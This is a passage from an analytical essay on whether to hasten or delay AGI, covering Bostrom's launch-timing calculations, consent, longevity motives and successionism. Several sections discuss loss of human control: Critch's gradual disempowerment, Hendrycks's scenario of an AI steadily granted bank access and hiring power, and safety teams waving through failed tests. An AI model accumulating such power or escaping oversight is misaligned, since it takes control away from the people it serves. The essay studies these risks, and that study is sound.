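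The criticism is justified, but the slow rise in life expectancy over recent decades gives Bostrom some support, since most people now alive probably can't count on ordinary medicine to save them. The omission matters most for the young, because a treatment could arrive in the decades they have left. It also matters for anyone content to survive as a copy, because their brain could be preserved until AGI can be launched safely.

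### Children and future generations

Jan Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment, objected that besides more years of good life for themselves, people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed and said the paper does discuss love for family. He thought the wish for the world to survive belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk.

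Even a weak wish of this kind changes the results considerably. Another commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, someone who cared only about their own life expectancy would do best to launch after 8 months, which gives them 1,120 years. Someone willing to accept 1,008 years could wait 11 years. Waiting that long would cut the risk of extinction from almost 19% to about 6%, and each person would lose relatively little because the promised life is so long.

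Other readers doubted that people have such wishes. Bostrom observed that governments spend much less on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste than on amenities for the present population, and often leave debts to later generations. This shows that people favour the present, but not that they are indifferent to extinction. One critic thought almost any politician would be horrified by a world where everyone lived happily but nobody could have children.

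The same critic thought that earlier generations who reasoned as Bostrom does would have gambled everything on very faint hopes of immortality. Under Bostrom's simplest model, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of success is at least about 3%, which rules out the faintest hopes. But a 4% chance of 1,400 years of life would still justify a 96% chance of extinction. If an earlier generation had taken that bet, probably nobody now alive would have been born.

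The basic formula can also be applied to the impersonal view, on which ordinary deaths during the wait matter much less because other people will live later. The main reason not to wait is then the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. If that chance is 0.1% (an invented figure) and a successful launch would end it, the best level of risk is 0.001/(0.105 + 0.001), or about 0.9%. Starting from a 50% risk, the wait would be about 38 years instead of 9.4. If the chance were 1% a year, the best level would be about 9% and the wait about 17 years. Someone who takes the impersonal view can therefore have a reason to hurry, but the reason is threats such as war and engineered diseases rather than ageing.

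Some philosophers think the person-affecting view is mistaken. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (Elliott, 2024) argues against every version of the idea that people are allowed to create happy lives but have no duty to. If Elliott is right, the calculations in Bostrom's 2026 paper assume a false theory. Their results could still matter to people unsure which theory is true, and they also describe what a purely self-interested person would want.

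### Häggström's reply and the question of consent

Bostrom says much of this himself. In a note above the online version, he says he had also planned to analyse the impersonal view, but set it aside for future work that "might never get done". He also leaves out digital minds with moral status, aliens and other topics that most educated people would find strange, though he considers them important. The models therefore can't be used to justify succession by conscious machines. He told commenters that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thought it might be one part of a better theory. He states in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

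Häggström finds these qualifications inadequate. He calls the restriction to people now alive "a kind of deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions readers draw. He argues that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially when superintelligence might arrive before the promised second half. He is particularly troubled that in some versions of the model, launching immediately is the best choice even at a 95% risk. This happens in the basic version when waiting does not improve safety.

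The paper's qualifications are clear enough that a careful reader should not take it as a recommendation. But Häggström has a point about its wording, because the surgery comparison and the advice to be "swift to harbor" are easy to remember and repeat without the assumptions behind them. Bostrom agreed with a commenter that people would plausibly quote the paper this way.

Häggström also distrusts such calculations when they favour caution. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. Häggström wrote in a 2016 book that he would be extremely uneasy if politicians took that literally as a guide to policy. A government that did could sacrifice enormous numbers of living people for a tiny gain in safety.

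Häggström's main objection is that Bostrom's paper contains "not a word about consent". He expects that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He considers it unacceptable paternalism to impose a 95% risk on people for their own good, even on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent, but would not require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a ban.

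Bostrom had already answered a similar complaint about the surgery comparison. He wrote that a patient makes the final decision about an operation, but an analysis of the risks can inform that decision whoever has the right to make it. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but a surgeon who believed that an operation would lengthen a patient's life would still need permission to perform it, and a launch would affect 8 billion people at once. The Future of Life Institute's survey suggests that most Americans would not consent to a launch at a risk of 20%.

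## How these motives could make AI more dangerous

Bostrom's models assume that whoever chooses the launch date knows the risk and gives equal weight to every living person's remaining years. Real developers may do neither. Someone who badly wants to live longer may be tempted to risk other people's lives, and someone who would welcome artificial heirs may not try very hard to keep AI under control.

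### Haste

The temptation to hurry appears most plainly in *Saying the quiet part out loud* (2023), a post on LessWrong, an online forum whose members often discuss AI risk. Its author wanted developers to balance caution and recklessness so that AGI arrives as late as possible, but still in time to save the author and the author's loved ones from dying. The author would welcome delays that made AI safer, but only within those people's lifetimes. Developers would then have to build AGI by that deadline, and everyone else would have to accept whatever risk remained.

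The author had never met anyone else who said this, and had faced suspicion or hostility when saying it at meetups. The post suggests that many people may hold the view secretly, or without admitting it to themselves, and that this could explain some of the disagreement about pausing AI. But we would hear just as little about the view if hardly anyone held it. *Alex P's Shortform* recalls an interview in which Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, said that many people may oppose slowing AI because they hope it will solve ageing and fear they would otherwise miss out. Her impression is an informed one, but her survey did not ask about this.

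Others defend building AGI quickly for the sake of everyone now alive. Matthew Barnett bases his case in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) largely on faster medical progress and greater prosperity for billions of people. He co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. His argument would be the same if he expected to die before AGI arrived, so it is not evidence that he fears for his own life.

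Developers who rush to build AGI in order to live longer also risk dying in a catastrophe it causes. In a forum discussion, Barnett says that if AI caused human extinction, Altman would die too. Several people who replied to *Saying the quiet part out loud* thought that most people could improve their own chances of survival more by making AI safe than by making it arrive sooner. One guessed that people in their twenties and thirties had only about a 10% chance of dying before AGI arrives.

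Suppose that waiting for AGI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and halving the wait raises it to 30%. A young person with a 10% chance of dying during the full wait has a 72% chance of reaching the longer life by waiting and about 66% by hurrying. For an 80-year-old with a 60% chance of dying during the full wait, hurrying raises the chance from 32% to about 44%. Apart from the 10%, these numbers are invented. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis are in their forties or have just turned 50, so they are probably closer to the young person's position. They might still want to hurry for a parent or a sick friend.

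Wanting to live can even make people more careful. One of the strongest supporters of the LessWrong post did not care about a glorious future that excluded everyone they loved, yet had supported alignment research for years. But this person admitted that these values make it hard to think clearly. Some alignment plans would have looked promising to anyone slightly less willing to notice their faults. Fear of death could therefore lead people to misjudge the risks and go ahead even when waiting would better serve their own interests.

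### Funding longevity research directly

A person who wants a longer life could pay for research on ageing and delay AGI until it is safer. Some supporters of longevity research argue that this would also reduce the danger from AI, because its builders would have more to lose. A builder who expects to live another 40 years can lose only that many in a catastrophe. If medicine offered 400 years, the builder could lose ten times as many and would have less to gain from AGI. In Bostrom's timing model, the best wait is also longer when people can expect to live longer without superintelligence.

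A doctor who replied to the LessWrong post was about 70% confident that medicine could reach longevity escape velocity within 20 years without superhuman AI. The doctor put the chance of an AI disaster at about 30% and so did not want to speed up AGI. An estimate as high as 70% is hard to reconcile with the slow rise in life expectancy, but even someone much less optimistic about medicine could prefer it to a 30% risk of death.

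However, longevity research may not work as a safety measure. It would do little if AGI arrives within ten years, because researchers are very unlikely to develop and test a treatment for ageing by then. It would also change few decisions if AGI builders mainly want money, scientific discovery or an advantage over rivals. Before funding longevity research for this reason, it would be worth asking AI researchers whether a longer life would make them more cautious.

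Partial progress against ageing could make AI more dangerous. If AI researchers concluded from new experiments that ageing is curable, but still expected to die before the cure, they would have more reason to hurry than people who think death is inevitable. A promising result in mice might therefore increase the pressure to build AI quickly, although a treatment that worked would reduce it. Developers could lower this risk by building AI specifically for biology, like the system that redesigned proteins for Retro Biosciences, instead of waiting for a general system to solve ageing. Slowing ageing would be valuable even if it had no effect on AI.

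### Weaker resistance to loss of control

Andrew Critch, whose recollections are probably the source of the estimate that 5 to 10% of AI developers would accept replacement, has described how successionism could contribute to extinction. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he expects an economy run by AI to gradually stop needing or serving people, which he calls industrial dehumanisation. He thinks between 1% and 10% of humans will willingly tolerate this and gain power as it continues, until AI replaces them too. Critch hopes to counter it by strengthening industries that exist to serve human needs, such as healthcare.

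In the discussion of *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he puts the chance of extinction through this process at 50% over about 25 years, in addition to a 35% chance of extinction from losing control of AI more directly. These are one researcher's guesses. But the group could plausibly be as small as he suggests, because a minority that owned most of the machines would need few human workers to go along with it.

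Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes a similar outcome without any successionists. In his story, a company's AI writes advertisements from detailed human instructions for a year. Because it does this well, managers let it plan whole campaigns, then give it access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Each step saves money, and companies that insist on human supervision fall behind, so managers may hand over control even if they want humans to stay in charge.

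If competition is this strong, changing managers' minds about succession would achieve little, because less cautious rivals would win their customers. Beliefs would matter more when someone has a real choice, such as when a legislator votes on an AI treaty or a safety team decides whether a failed test should stop a launch. A team member who thought the AI would be a good heir might consider the failure less serious than a colleague who thought it could mean the end of everything worth having. This danger is credible but would be hard to detect, since the team member could give ordinary technical reasons for going ahead.

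Successionism can also remove one of the arguments for delaying AI. *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that simple utilitarian reasoning doesn't favour slowing AI to reduce existential risk without a further assumption, such as that the AIs would lack morally valuable consciousness or that misaligned AI would cause immense suffering. Someone who expects conscious, happy AIs to inherit the world rejects both assumptions. They would still have reason to wait if they were unsure whether the AIs would be conscious, or if they cared about the people a takeover would kill.

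Faggella's conditions for a worthy successor give him a reason to delay, and Shiller rules out replacing people by force, so neither view excuses a careless launch. But people may start with a demanding version of successionism and end up defending a much looser one. Jan Kulveit has observed that successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then treat this as support for whichever succession is likely if nobody intervenes. A successionist who sincerely wants a worthy successor should be willing to support testing and delay, even when a rival might launch first.

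### Comforting beliefs among AI builders

In a 2025 essay on the memetics of successionism (how its ideas spread and compete), Kulveit tried to explain why the view might appeal to people who build AI. He started from a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its errors. Contradictory beliefs also produce errors, which people feel as discomfort. An idea that removes the contradiction brings relief, so people are likely to adopt and spread it, whether or not it is true.

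AI builders face a particularly sharp contradiction: most know the argument that humans would struggle to control much more powerful minds, yet they work to create such minds and want to think of themselves as good. Kulveit adds other sources of discomfort that also affect people outside the industry: sadness at becoming obsolete, dread of extinction, fear of being on the wrong side of history, and a conflict with the belief that technology usually makes life better. Believing that replacing humanity would be a noble step in evolution lets builders see themselves as heroes and makes extinction seem less terrible.

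People assemble successionist views from existing ideas, such as complaints about human cruelty, concern for the moral status of AI, and claims that history has a direction. Kulveit thinks chatbots could also help spread these views, because users who become attached to chatbots that claim to be conscious may repeat the chatbots' talk of partnership between humans and AI. He also recognises that successionism is one of the less common ways for builders to relieve the discomfort. They can instead decide that the risk is low, or that it is better for responsible people to reach AGI first.

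Some readers objected that certain successionists may never have felt the distress that the theory relies on, because they have always assumed that progress is good. Others may have reached their view by thinking about consciousness and value. Readers also objected that the same kind of explanation applies to people who fear AI, who might enjoy having a terrible secret or find it restful to believe that disaster is almost certain. Kulveit conceded that beliefs about AI risk are a strange case too. He replied that questions about value and the distant future are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and that hardly any philosophers endorse the successionism he had in mind. Shiller shows that a philosopher can argue carefully for replacement, although his version would do little to justify a company taking risks without people's permission.

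Researchers could test the theory by asking people about succession before they join an AI company and again two years later, and comparing their answers with those of similar applicants who took other jobs. If Kulveit is right, approval of replacement should rise more among those who joined, especially those who think AI is very dangerous, and should fall when people leave. Reminding builders of the risks should also make replacement more attractive to them. If successionists mostly held their views before they entered the field, the theory would explain much less. No one appears to have published such a study.

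The history of individual successionists gives Kulveit's theory mixed support at best. Moravec welcomed machine heirs in the 1980s, when superintelligence was too distant to cause him much guilt. Yudkowsky was willing to accept succession as a teenager, before he had built anything, and gave up his early plans once he fully recognised the danger. The theory would more naturally predict that recognising the danger made succession more appealing.

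Barnett's case shows how hard it is to interpret a change of mind. In 2023 he said it would be very bad if people gradually handed power to AIs whose values then drifted, leading to human disempowerment or extinction. In 2025 he and his colleagues at Mechanize argued that full automation was inevitable and worth speeding up. A critic saw this as a good example of clever people finding reasons to see themselves as heroes. Another reader thought the founders had held similar views long before they started the company. Barnett replied that he had chosen his words poorly in 2023, and that he objects mainly to AIs taking power by force. He thinks a peaceful transfer through law and trade would probably be good or at least neutral. The sequence fits both Kulveit's theory and Barnett's own account.

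### Deciding for everyone

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It observes that one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost control of it. By this definition, a developer who deliberately hands the world to an AI successor has exercised control, while people who wanted their grandchildren to run the world have lost it. A handover that goes exactly as its designers intended could therefore be a loss of control for almost everyone else.

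Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes Altman saying that if he weren't involved in AI, he would wonder, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" Torres argues that people planning for AI to govern the world have not thought enough about how the transition would happen, and that the transition might lead to war. Torres presents this as a hypothesis and supports only debate and persuasion. The hypothesis is plausible because governments that expected a rival's AI to take over permanently would have a strong reason to attack first or sabotage the project.

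Torres also claims that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people reject rule by superintelligent AI. Polls show widespread opposition, but nothing close to unanimity. Some advocates expect people to change their minds once they understand what a good future with AI would offer. That may happen, which is a reason to persuade people before a launch, but it does not entitle a company to act as though they had already agreed.

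Delaying AGI also affects people who have not consented to the delay. Barnett says he will fight regulations that he believes would cause billions of deaths by slowing medical progress. In an open letter that Torres quotes, Scott Alexander argues that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would leave humanity in "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Neither launching AGI nor waiting can have everyone's agreement, so requiring unanimous consent would make either choice illegitimate.

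The two choices still differ, because a legislature that delays AI can change its mind next year, while nobody can reverse a launch that kills everyone. *Saying the quiet part out loud* raises the worry that a pause would be hard to lift in practice because governments are better at adding rules than removing them. This is a good reason to give a pause an end date or regular reviews. A government also has to answer to at least some of the people affected, whereas a company's founders can act on their private hopes without telling anyone.

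Even people who all wanted longer lives would disagree about when to launch AGI, because the old have reason to want it sooner than the young do. As the same author noted, there would be no fair way to compensate people who died before the launch. A vote might settle the date, but people who were outvoted could die as a result.

### Rulers who never die and minds that others own

Longer life could cause problems even if AI never harmed anyone directly. In the discussion of *Against immortality*, one writer worries that if people had been immortal for the past thousand years, a global dictator might have prevented much of the moral progress made in that time. A ruler's death has sometimes ended harsh policies. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, the Soviet government announced the release of more than a million prisoners, and Spain held free elections two years after Franco died in 1975.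 But a ruler's death doesn't always end the regime, and North Korea's ruling family has kept power through the deaths of two leaders.

Another participant replies that good and brilliant people would live longer too, and would have far more people and resources than any tyrant. This is less reassuring if the tyrant controls who receives the treatment. AI could make the problem much worse by replacing the soldiers and police whose obedience dictators now need. A ruler with a cure for ageing and an army of machines would have little to fear from old age or a mutiny. The machines would probably matter more than the cure, since a long-lived ruler without them could still lose power in a coup.

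Uploads would be vulnerable in ways no biological person is. Suppose a woman pays a company to run her emulation, and an employee steals a copy of the file. The thief could start the copy on another computer and force it to work, threaten it, or torture it for information. If the computer ran a thousand times faster than a brain, the copy would experience more than five years in a single weekend. The thief could then delete it and start again from the stolen file, and the woman might never find out.

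The company might not need to steal anything if the law treated uploads as property. It could copy a skilled engineer a million times and restart each copy every morning, so that none remembered the previous day's work or had time to organise a protest. An ambitious politician could make a million copies of himself to run a government. At first the copies would share his aims and could be unusually loyal to one another, though they might quarrel once their experiences diverged.

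If emulations turn out not to be conscious, nobody would suffer in these cases, though a thief could still extract the original person's passwords and secrets from a stolen copy. Encryption, legal rights for uploads and hardware that runs only authorised copies would help. But an upload would need this protection for as long as its file existed, since a single theft could create victims centuries later. Some people who hope to escape death by uploading may decide they would rather die than take that risk.

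Access could also be unequal. Thelot (2026) argues in *The AI Apocalypse* that only an elite could afford uploading, and points to how present AI systems already reproduce social inequalities. Bias in a hiring program, for example, is weak evidence about the eventual price of uploading, since many former luxuries are now cheap. However, a few years of exclusive access could give the first buyers lasting power over everyone else.

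### The comparison with religious apocalypse

Some critics trace all these hopes to older religious ones. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) compares popular books about robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In both, he finds, believers feel alienated from the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. For authors such as Moravec and Kurzweil, the body's limits cause the alienation and the new world is virtual. People enter it by transferring their minds to machines, and become immortal by having those minds copied.

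*Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, ThePrint's excerpt from a later book by Geraci, traces technology's promise of salvation to Christian theology. Many people who adopt this hope have no conscious religious belief. Geraci has suggested that people who lose confidence in religious promises of immortality may seek it in science. He says he neither supports nor rejects religious or technological salvation.

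In many apocalyptic stories, terrible upheaval has to come before paradise. A developer who thought of AI this way might regard mass unemployment, or even many deaths, as a necessary stage instead of a reason to stop. Believing that paradise is inevitable could also make caution seem pointless. Geraci's evidence comes from popular books. It shows a shared pattern in what the writers imagined, but not that engineers accept greater risks because of it.

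Thelot extends the comparison to people who fear AI. Their story also has a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of trial and a few experts who might save everyone. Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse, and concludes that warnings about AI are more interesting as expressions of ancient anxiety than as guidance for policy.

A belief's religious origins can't show that it is false. They can reduce the weight of someone's testimony, if they suggest that the person would have believed the same thing whatever the evidence. A scientist who warned of an approaching asteroid would also be describing a catastrophe that only a few experts could prevent, and people would check the warning with a telescope. Similarly, drug trials will show whether medicine can slow ageing, and tests of AI systems can show whether they deceive their makers, however much either claim resembles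 scripture.

### Torres on transhumanism and extinction

Torres argues that the plans transhumanists often present as the humane alternative to succession by machines would also end in human extinction. First, people would create posthumans or become them. Then posthumans would replace ordinary people. Torres accepts that someone can want the first step without the second, and calls this the coexistence view, but considers it implausible because ordinary humans would have no economic or political use in a world run by posthumans and would take up resources that the posthumans wanted.

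The argument identifies a gap in many transhumanist plans, which cover people who change in much more detail than those who choose not to. It resembles Kulveit and colleagues' account of how people could lose their influence once institutions no longer needed them. But societies do not always abandon those they don't need. Many countries support retired and severely disabled people who will never work again, and some protect wild animals at considerable expense. Whether posthumans did the same would depend on their values and on how intensely they competed, so extinction is a serious possibility but not the certainty that Torres describes.

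Torres calls Silicon Valley's dominant worldview TESCREAL and applies the label to transhumanists, AI successionists and others. It is an acronym for seven movements, including transhumanism, extropianism and effective altruism (which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources). The label helps trace shared history, since many of these people read the same authors and belonged to the same circles, but it is a poor guide to what someone wants done about AI. Verdon wants to build it as fast as possible, while Yudkowsky now warns that it could kill everyone.

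Torres acknowledges such disagreements and describes the dispute between transhumanists and AI successionists as one over which kind of extinction is best. Few of the people Torres includes would accept that description. For example, Torres counts Alexander as a supporter of human extinction, although Alexander has defended humanity's right not to make way for a superior species.

The word "extinction" also covers very different events. *Homo sapiens* would end if an AI killed everyone, but it would also end if every person freely chose to become posthuman over several centuries, and in that case nobody need die. Torres has argued elsewhere, with some qualifications, that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On that view, there would be little wrong with a transformation that everyone chose and nobody suffered from. Torres's objection is strongest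 on behalf of people who would refuse to change and might then have no secure place in a posthuman world.
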